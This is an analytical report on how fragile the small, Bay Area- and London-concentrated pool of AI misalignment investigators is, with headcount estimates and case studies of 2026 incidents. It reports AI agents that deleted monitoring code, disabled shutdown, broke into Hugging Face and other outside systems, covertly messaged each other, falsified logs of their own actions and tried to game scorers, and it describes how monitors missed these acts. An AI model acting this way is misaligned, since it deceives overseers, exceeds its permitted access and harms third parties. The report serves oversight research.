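# How fragile is the small pool of experts who can detect AI misalignment?

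## What detecting misalignment requires, and why the capacity might be fragile

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person uses a working system to cause harm. Misalignment is possible because developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its aims line by line. They adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model's output scores well on training tasks, which can leave it with habits that nobody chose and that nobody can identify by reading the parameters. Finding those habits in the most advanced models is specialist work. Between a few hundred and a few thousand people can do it, most of them in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, so it is reasonable to ask whether a war, a pandemic, emigration or a funding collapse could remove the ability along with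 the people.

### Detection, diagnosis and correction

Suppose an AI company discovers that its coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own, has deleted the code that monitored its actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research discussion site Alignment Forum, uses this example. Noticing the deletion is detection, establishing why it happened is diagnosis, and fixing the problem is correction. The right fix depends on the diagnosis. If the agent was trying to make the program faster and cut a component that looked slow, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them will be enough. If the agent deleted the code to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter too, and the company will need something sturdier and more expensive. After the correction, someone must check that the fix removed the cause and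 did not merely hide the symptom, which again requires diagnosis.

In the post's stricter usage, an action counts as misalignment only if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway; harm that the system caused without realising it is a mistake. The wider definition is more practical for incidents, since investigators have to start work before they know which of the two they are looking at. But the stricter one shows why diagnosis is the harder half. The post lists ten worrying behaviours for which investigators later found fairly innocent explanations. In one, models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even under instructions not to, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared once the researchers spelled out that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. *Model Incrimination*, a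 paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, starts from the same point, that a worrying action alone cannot establish misalignment. (The ten cases are a selection to make an argument, so they say little about what share of alarms are false.)

### Four ways of looking

What an investigator can do depends heavily on how much access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three grades. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model questions and see its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and the ability to retrain the model.

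**Testing behaviour** is the least demanding way to detect misalignment. Researchers build a situation in which a model might misbehave, run the model in it and read the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this by writing simulated deployments and running them through Petri, its open-source tool for auditing models over many turns of conversation. Black-box access is enough in principle, but testers need it before release, and the safeguards on a finished product can hide what the underlying model can do. Testers also need computing power for repeated trials, and rate limits can keep outsiders from running enough of them for a statistically meaningful result. Time is often scarcer than access or computing power. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with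 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Behavioural tests have two weaknesses. First, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it was. Second, a test covers only what its designer thought of. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were supposed to run offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The company's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Once the company built such a test, Claude Mythos 5, the model that behaved worst in the incidents, took a severely harmful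 action in roughly 80% of runs. The company had the model and could have built the test earlier, but nobody had thought of it. This is some evidence that judgment about where to look is the scarce input in behavioural testing, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

**Reading the chain of thought**, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, requires little equipment, but the developer has to hand over the raw text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases, which depend on voluntary reports, usually lack it. A careful reader is enough for a few transcripts, but for thousands an investigator needs a second model to do a first pass and has to pay for the computing. The post on warning shots treats the chain of thought as the main source of hypotheses, because an investigator cannot learn which question to ask from a yes-or-no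 detector, however accurate it is.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead people who know such text well. During its incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was a simulation, and Anthropic's first public account largely accepted this. The company later took a different view. It showed fresh copies of the same model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they labelled 79% of the pieces as likely products of real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion for about 1% of actions. An automated monitor that read the chain of thought would have missed the incident because it also accepted the model's reasoning.

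**Examining internals**, or interpretability, requires the most specialised people and the deepest access. In one study, OpenAI examined a model that training on inaccurate health information had caused to misbehave more broadly. The researchers compared answers with and without the misbehaviour, calculated which internal features contributed more to the bad ones, and then altered the strength of those features to see whether the behaviour changed. This can't be done through a chat window, because an investigator needs the model's activations, software to make them readable, and computing power to run the model with its internals exposed.

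The method is attractive because it does not rely on the model's own account of itself, but its results are still modest. To study its incidents, Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into paragraphs of text and another that scores how closely they resemble single words. The first can produce false statements and the second is crude, so the company gave weight mainly to cases where their results agreed. Even then, it described the result for Mythos 5 as weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state. The company says it has more trust in the chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

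**Reconstructing an incident from logs** starts with a search, which can be enormous. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the wider search found nothing else as severe.

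After the search, investigators run experiments. They take a saved transcript, cut it at a decision point, edit the evidence, and run the model from there many times. In one experiment, they started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading a malicious software package to a public repository. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of runs containing a statement that it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside its permitted area stayed near 45%. This is probably the most informative result in Anthropic's assessment, and nobody could have learned it from reading the original transcript alone. Such experiments require the full message history, the saved state of the files, and access to the exact model.

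Outsiders find all this much harder. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, examined the break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts and roughly $400,000 of computing credits, but they could not query the main model involved. METR thinks a proper investigation would be a much larger job. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR says it would require: running every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

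### The argument that the capacity is fragile

Detection capacity therefore consists of people, model access, computing power, tools and the authority to use them. The argument that it is fragile begins with the people and has six premises, each of which must be tested against a different kind of evidence.

1. Few people hold the skill. Headcounts bear on this directly. Records of who found the misbehaviour in real incidents are a useful check, since a job title does not prove that its holder can diagnose anything.
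2. Those people cluster in a few employers and cities. Staff lists and office locations can settle most of this.
3. One shock can hit many of them at once. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure: a single event disables several backups that looked independent. The evidence comes from models and forecasts of war and pandemic, and from losses of staff and funding that the field has already had.
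4. Replacement is slow. Histories of other sciences that lost their experts bear on this, as do cases where practical know-how disappeared or somebody recovered it. Training programmes show how fast new people arrive, although they say less about how soon a newcomer is any good.
5. Tools and AI systems cannot yet stand in for the experts. Controlled experiments are the best evidence, among them *AuditBench* (2026), which evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. Field experience helps too. METR had to leave much of its reading to AI agents and found their judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers, but also thought the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without them.
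6. AI development continues through the shock. This needs forecasts of what a given disaster would do to chip supply, data centres and the companies themselves, and it is the premise with the least direct evidence behind it.

The last premise matters because the value of detection is proportional to how much there is to detect. If a war destroyed the large data centres and scattered both the people who build models and the people who check them, detection capacity would fall to nearly nothing, but there would be few new models to examine. Some danger would remain, since models already in use would keep running wherever the hardware survived. But the problem would be much smaller than if a shock of the same size removed the checkers and left the builders at work.

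This puts the second premise in some tension with the sixth. Many of the people who detect misalignment work in the same cities as the people who develop AI, often for the same companies, so a physical disaster that reaches one group will tend to reach the other, which makes it more likely that development stops when detection does. Financial shocks and management decisions can affect the experts alone. A fall in philanthropic funding could close non-profit evaluators without delaying any training runs, and a company could cut its safety staff and keep its engineers. Automation also weakens the link, because development depends less on any group of people as AI systems carry out more of the research. It is unclear whether a war or a pandemic would slow development, and the answer probably differs between disasters.

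### Whether access or authority is the real limit

A sceptic can accept all six premises and still think that the real bottleneck is what work developers permit. On this view, there are already enough capable people to do that work, so adding or losing some would change little.

The claim about access has good support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers share more, they do so under individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits, of which the lowest describes the best current practice and the top two are not yet feasible. More funding would pay for more assessors, but it would not necessarily improve the terms on which they get access.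 METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but in the investigation it published that month, OpenAI defined the period under study, agreed the list of questions and could redact non-public information. METR could not use the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it.

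A correct diagnosis of misalignment also achieves nothing unless someone has the authority and the will to act on it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that safe AI is possible but will not arrive without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard the world tries, including its political will and investment in safety work. Neither was discussing how many people can detect misalignment, and serious investment would presumably pay for more of them, so their remarks only partly support the sceptic.

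The post on warning shots responds to the complaint that developers will never withdraw a misaligned model. Developers have many options short of withdrawal. They can accept a less useful product in exchange for closer monitoring, or give their safety teams more staff and computing power. Some of the resistance also comes from people who doubt that misalignment is real, and concrete evidence might persuade them. Their doubt is reasonable, since most past alarms in the post's list had mundane explanations, so convincing them would take a great deal of careful diagnostic work. If that is right, the authority to act depends partly on experts doing this work.

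Anthropic had complete access to its own models, transcripts and training data, but still could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. This counts against the sceptic's argument about access, because more access would not have helped, though better methods or more time from skilled people might have. Providing access also takes experts' time. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers need experienced staff to set up safeguards for outside evaluators, and that these staff may not exist or may have no time. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for deep access, also describe talent bottlenecks among auditors and advise policymakers to watch for the supply of auditors becoming too concentrated.

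Losing a few outside evaluators today might matter less than the headcount suggests, because outsiders mostly lack access to the companies' models. Losing people inside the companies would probably matter more, because an employee who investigates the company's own models has both the skill and the access, and both go when that person leaves. The access outsiders do have depends on relationships as well as contracts. METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that it considered this when making judgment calls about drafting and redaction. An equally skilled replacement team would have to rebuild those relationships before it saw any transcripts.

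## Counts of the people and where they work

The most detailed count of the field is a blog post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* by Stephen McAleese (2025). He estimated that 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each equal to one person's full working time) were doing technical AI safety work at 67 active organisations in September 2025. He put roughly another 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. A second version of the post has 620 technical FTEs at 68 organisations, but it lists Apart Research twice.

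Not all of the 604 look for misalignment. Technical AI safety in this sense also includes security, forecasting, abstract theory and work on jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and they are mostly a misuse problem.

### How good the count is

McAleese found organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites. He estimated each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work, and calls the final number "an intuitive guess". For the AI companies, he inferred staff numbers from research agendas and papers, and included only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. He estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 full-time equivalents, though one commenter thought its safety team had more than 40.

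McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year is less reliable than his headcount. His model gives every organisation its present size from the year it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 would have guessed at most 30 people in total, against about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Because the model overstates the early years, actual growth was probably faster. His counts of 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 604 in 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year, although some of that rise may come from organisations he missed the first time. He recalled in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that his 2022 model had 28%. There seems to be no 2026 edition, but if the 21% trend held, the total would have reached about 730 by September 2026.

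Several commenters thought the total was too low. A university researcher objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, and that many academics work on AI safety without using the label. McAleese accepted this and gave the example of a language-model researcher who isn't counted in his total but divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

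Another reader used McAleese's revisions to estimate the size of the error. In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 people were doing technical safety research in 2016, and by 2025 he had raised that estimate to more than 100. The reader argued that if each edition adds people who had already been working in the field for years, the current figure is probably also too low, and the true one would be 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs. But McAleese had also changed his model between editions. The old one started each organisation at one FTE and grew it steadily, so switching to the new one would have raised the past figures even if the list had stayed the same.

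The total of 604 also includes some overcounting, because 48 of it comes from MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train or host other researchers. The undercount looks larger, but nobody has measured either.

### Employers

Across all 604, no employer dominates. The largest, the UK AI Security Institute, has 8% of the FTEs, and the ten largest together have 48%. The Herfindahl index, which measures concentration by summing the squares of the employers' shares, is 0.032, the same as for a field of 31 equal-sized employers.

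The distribution is different in evaluation and interpretability, the specialties closest to detection. McAleese assigns 100 FTEs to evaluation, all in three organisations: the UK institute (50), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19). He assigns 122 to interpretability, in ten groups, of which Anthropic (40) and the start-up Goodfire (29) hold 57%. By the same index, evaluation is as concentrated as a field of between two and three equal-sized employers, and interpretability as a field of five.

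These figures are crude because each organisation gets a single category. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are classed as interpretability researchers, although the company also audits its models' behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is counted in a miscellaneous category. Classifying people by their own work would make both specialties look less concentrated, but it would not add many more independent evaluators the size of METR.

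### Cities

Fourteen organisations in McAleese's table have at least 15 FTEs. The locations below are those of their main offices.

| Organisation | Technical FTEs | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | London |
| Anthropic | 40 | Bay Area |
| METR | 31 | Bay Area |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | London |
| Apart Research | 30 | Distributed |
| Goodfire | 29 | Bay Area |
| MATS | 20 | Bay Area |
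| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 | Bay Area |
| Apollo Research | 19 | London |
| Constellation | 18 | Bay Area |
| OpenAI | 15 | Bay Area |
| FAR AI | 15 | Bay Area |
| Transluce | 15 | Bay Area |
| David Krueger's group | 15 | Cambridge (as listed) |

The Bay Area organisations in the table have 203 FTEs and the London ones have 99, which together make up half of the 604. Five smaller groups are also clearly based in the Bay Area (the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the research groups of Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song) and two in London (Conjecture and the London Initiative). Adding these seven brings the share to roughly 60%, with about 40% in the Bay Area and 20% in London. Counting the remaining start-ups that are in San Francisco would raise the share, while accounting for remote staff and branch offices would lower it.

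Evaluation staff are concentrated in London and interpretability staff in the Bay Area. London has 69 of the 100 evaluation FTEs, and METR in Berkeley has the rest. At least 84 of the 122 interpretability FTEs, those at Anthropic, Goodfire and Transluce, are in the Bay Area. A disaster in either place would therefore spare much of the specialty concentrated in the other. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who designs behavioural tests can't simply take over the analysis of a model's activations.

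Some of these groups share a building. The Indian Express says METR's office is in a Berkeley coworking space shared with various AI safety groups. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is one floor up. These are separate organisations, but a fire or an infection spreading through the building could affect several of them at once.

McAleese's tables count few people outside the West. The technical table has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, or less than 2% of the total. The non-technical table has four more Chinese organisations, with 35 FTEs between them. These low numbers are probably due as much to gaps in the search as to a real scarcity of such groups. The academic who criticised the count suggested looking for omissions among Chinese research institutes. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking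 in AI* lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with government institutes similar to Britain's, and the tables omit most of these institutes.

It is hard to say how much these institutes add to detection capacity. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States that the company allowed to test it. Skilled staff in Tokyo or Singapore could not have examined the model, however many there were.

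### Inside the AI companies

McAleese's table lists 85 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, or 14% of the field. For a later Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), the London business-intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. Those 373 made up a little over 3% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

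The columnist Parmy Olson had first asked the companies for their own figures, but they declined. Glass.ai then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It deliberately counted generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. It also defined safety broadly, including security and the prevention of psychosis in users as well as alignment. Many of the 373 may therefore not work on misalignment. The search will also have missed people whose public profiles give little detail about their work.

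OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, and again gave no numbers of their own. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams, and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its people spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI. The companies have an interest in a larger figure and could settle the matter by publishing their own counts. But Anthropic's objection has merit, because an engineer who trains models may well be among the first to notice one behaving strangely, and would appear on neither list.

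Replacing McAleese's count of 85 company staff with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the field's total to about 890 and the companies' share from 14% to 42%. The two sets of figures are six months apart and use different definitions, so this only illustrates how much the result depends on the definition. If company staff, who have better access, make up two-fifths of the field, decisions by the managers of a few companies could remove much more of the working capacity than McAleese's table suggests.

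The companies are also growing. A commenter on McAleese's post noted that OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and guessed that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year. OpenAI's total includes sales staff and lawyers, so it is a poor measure of its research staff. But if the guess is right and safety research grows at 21% a year, the number of safety researchers for each person working to make AI more capable falls by about 7 to 14% a year, even if no one leaves.

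### What evaluators say about hiring

Unfilled posts at an employer with money indicate the supply of experts better than a staff list does. METR is the clearest example. McAleese put its staff at 31 FTEs in September 2025, and The Indian Express still called it a 30-person organisation in April 2026. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, later reported around 35 employees and said that chief executive Beth Barnes had been struggling to hire enough researchers despite raising substantial funds. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 at the time.

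That is close to what the companies offer in cash. According to Segye Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, Anthropic was advertising alignment research posts at $350,000 to $500,000, and OpenAI a post on mitigating risks from advanced AI at $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares. METR may be losing candidates who want shares. It may also be causing part of the shortage by setting a very high hiring standard. But an organisation that investigates frontier models has good reasons for a high standard, and its trouble finding people who meet it is probably the closest thing to direct evidence of how many such people exist.

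As AI developers give outside researchers more access, the number of qualified outsiders becomes a real limit. In October 2026, Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions to an arrangement that puts six METR researchers inside Anthropic with the access of employees. Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs welcomed it but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff. Krell was commenting from outside, and six good researchers might find a great deal. But six people are about a sixth of METR's staff. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and placing six researchers at each would require 24, more than two-thirds of its staff.

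The position at the UK AI Security Institute is less clear. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, against $10 million for its American equivalent. On an older hiring page, the institute says it has recruited more than 30 technical staff and is "scaling rapidly", and it does not mention any difficulty.

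In October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight openings on its job board. Four were general invitations to express interest rather than specific vacancies, including one for technical roles in "agentic controls and forensics", which sounds close to the diagnostic work needed after incidents. Employers often keep such invitations open because good candidates are rare, but they are also an easy way to collect names, so they are weak evidence of whether such candidates are scarce.

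Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads the institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. He chose the job over one at a technology company in San Francisco. People like him give London capacity that it would otherwise lack, but they can also leave again fairly easily.

LinkedIn found that hiring demand for AI safety jobs rose 91% in a year, according to Segye Ilbo. LinkedIn's category includes technical research, policy and building safeguards into products, so the figure can't be compared with McAleese's 21%. It does suggest that METR will have more competition for the people it wants to hire.

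### Signs that the field is widening

The published literature has grown much faster than McAleese's headcount. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how safety research neglects harm to Black people, classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences roughly tripled in size between 2020 and 2025, but the share of papers on safety still rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

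Language models classified the papers from their titles and abstracts in two stages. The first stage screened every paper, and the second checked whether safety was a main goal or a side note. Another model agreed with the second-stage labels 85% of the time, though much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most papers pass. A human reviewed 34 of the disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. Some labels will be wrong, but errors on that scale could hardly produce a 38-fold increase.

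Paper counts are an imperfect measure of how many people work in the field, because one prolific group can publish ten papers in a year and some researchers may have begun calling their work "safety" as the term became fashionable. Even so, most conference papers have several authors, and 604 FTEs, many of them at organisations that rarely publish at conferences, seem unlikely to have written most of the 1,282 papers. This supports the commenters who thought that McAleese had missed much of academia. Probably thousands of people do some technical safety research.

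The breakdown by subject is less encouraging, because Silva's categories closest to investigating a misbehaving model are much smaller than those for other safety work. Of 2,182 safety papers over the six years, 761 were mainly about interpretability, 422 about red-teaming and 398 about alignment training.

| Main subject of the paper | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
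| Auditing and third-party evaluation | 13 |
| Model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave, for study) | 3 |
| Control (limiting the harm that a misaligned model could do) | 2 |

Together these come to 50 papers, or 2.3%. Only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, where real incidents happen.

This count understates the amount of diagnostic work. It assigns each paper one main subject, so an interpretability paper that uncovers a hidden aim counts only as interpretability. Many of the most relevant investigations, such as METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in, also appear as company or evaluator reports rather than conference papers. Still, most of the people behind the year's 1,282 papers study how models compute, attack them or train them to behave, so the total doesn't show that the world has a large reserve of diagnosticians.

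### Who could diagnose a frontier model

No survey has counted the people who could diagnose a misbehaving frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models), and existing counts allow only a rough guess. In McAleese's table, the people working on evaluation, interpretability, control and chain-of-thought monitoring add up to 237 full-time equivalents at 16 organisations. Including everyone he lists at Google DeepMind and OpenAI brings the total to 282.

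Some of these people could not do the job, such as engineers who build testing software and researchers who have only worked on small models. The count also leaves out people who could do it, because McAleese undercounted the companies and some capable people work in academia or on product teams. The people left out may well outnumber those wrongly included. But academics seldom have full access to a frontier model, so they have had little practice on one, and it is unclear how quickly skill with small open models carries over. METR's trouble filling well-paid posts also suggests that far fewer people are qualified than the thousands who publish.

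A plausible guess is that a few hundred people can detect AI misalignment, but the true number could be much lower or higher. A useful survey would have to ask people whether they have traced a model's misbehaviour to its cause, what access they had, and whether they could do it again without the colleagues who helped them.

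## Who found the misbehaviour in real incidents

Nobody has run such a survey, but the AI incidents of 2026 provide some of the same information. In several of them, the organisations involved published who noticed the misbehaviour, how long that took and who then tried to explain it. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw. About 700 of OpenAI's agents ended up attacking the platform.

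### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and ended after Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intrusion was flagged by the company's system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first had refused to help, because the safety filters couldn't tell an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

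It is unclear how quickly a person noticed. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The Wall Street Journal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, put detection two days before the attack ended, which would be Saturday 11 July. Both could be true if the system flagged the intrusion on Saturday and nobody acted on it until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests something like this happened.

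None of this work required expertise in misalignment. By 16 July, Hugging Face could say what the attacker had broken into and that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, but not which model it ran on.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had missed several earlier chances to find out. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages through a software package server, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic crashed the server, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline,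 and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

The main problem seems to have been that information about the agents' behaviour did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests. A shortage of experts is a poor explanation, because OpenAI employs people who study such behaviour, and at least two groups in the company had seen the agents' message board by late June. Still, an alignment researcher on call might have read the June alert differently. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers who were running the evaluation. OpenAI says the automated review system it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents'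 dangerous actions, but it had not applied that system to these tests.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into its cloud systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that the name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Identifying the culprit therefore took 11 days from the start of the attack and depended on evidence from both companies.

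### Three outsiders and the agents' motives

In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers, including the large cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, were checking its understanding of what the models had done on the affected networks. It brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour. METR lists the team as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood.

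The team was due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The conclusions it could draw changed a great deal as OpenAI released more data.

- **29–31 July.** The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and asked for more. They received about 200 further transcripts, and the full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. Their first draft said that they could not draw confident conclusions.
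- **5–6 August.** They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that most of the authors were missing from their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share of relevant activity in the set at roughly 30%.
- **15–16 August.** OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators now had a little over 90% of the activity on it.

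The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If the investigation had stopped after two days, as planned, the public would probably not know about the falsification.

The investigation used few people and a lot of computing. Three people spent six days on site, so the roughly $400,000 of free credits comes to about $22,000 per person per day. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the team could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. Safety filters blocked the investigators' analysis until OpenAI let them use a model without the filters. The staff at Hugging Face also had their analysis blocked by safety filters. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

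Most of that computing went on AI agents that analysed the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. METR gives examples of these analyst agents' poor judgment. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyst agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and they tended to accept the attackers' point of view. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the analyst agents were lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed such lies.

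They could not check everything by hand either. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, and had no time to read much of what three of them found, including the one on how agents evaded security checks. As METR acknowledges, three people could not have done the job in the time without AI agents, but more skilled readers would have made the result more trustworthy. (Whether AI auditors can do better under controlled conditions is a separate question, for which there are experiments.)

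The METR and OpenAI reports both came out on 26 August, but they differ on the motive. OpenAI's report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions online, and it treats the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal them. The evidence at Hugging Face fits this account well. Schneier (2026) notes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a similar test.

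METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer in a forbidden way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the answers.

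METR's explanation is more convincing, because agents that can already produce the answers have little reason to steal them. OpenAI may only have worded its version loosely, but the two explanations lead to different fixes. A company that thinks its agents were trying to steal the answers will hide the answers better, which would not stop agents from falsifying their records. The investigators could not tell from the intrusion logs which explanation was right. They needed the agents' written reasoning and enough of the surrounding transcripts to understand messages that were unclear on their own.

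Nobody outside OpenAI has examined how the models came to behave like this. The terms of METR's investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's researchers did look at the training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they found that agents learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the intended tools were missing or broken, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. This account is plausible, but only OpenAI has the data to check it.

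### Other cases

The table lists six detected episodes of AI agents misbehaving, four of them from the OpenAI case. The delay is the time from the start of the activity until a person or an automated alarm detected it.

| Episode | Who noticed | What they noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents start leaving each other messages (12 May) | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using the message board | About 2 weeks |
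| Agents take control of OpenAI's package server (26 June) | Security tool and responders | Network scanning, then a crashed server | 1 day for the scanning, 9 for the takeover |
| Agents attack Hugging Face (9 July) | Hugging Face | A pattern in its security alerts | 2 to 4 days |
| Agents break into OpenAI's cloud systems (19 July) | Security tool and responders | Unusual account activity | Same day |
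| Claude models break into three organisations (from April) | Anthropic | Old test transcripts, once it searched them | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Agents target outsiders during a UK government test (25 July) | UK AI Security Institute | Unusual data transfers | Up to 3 days |

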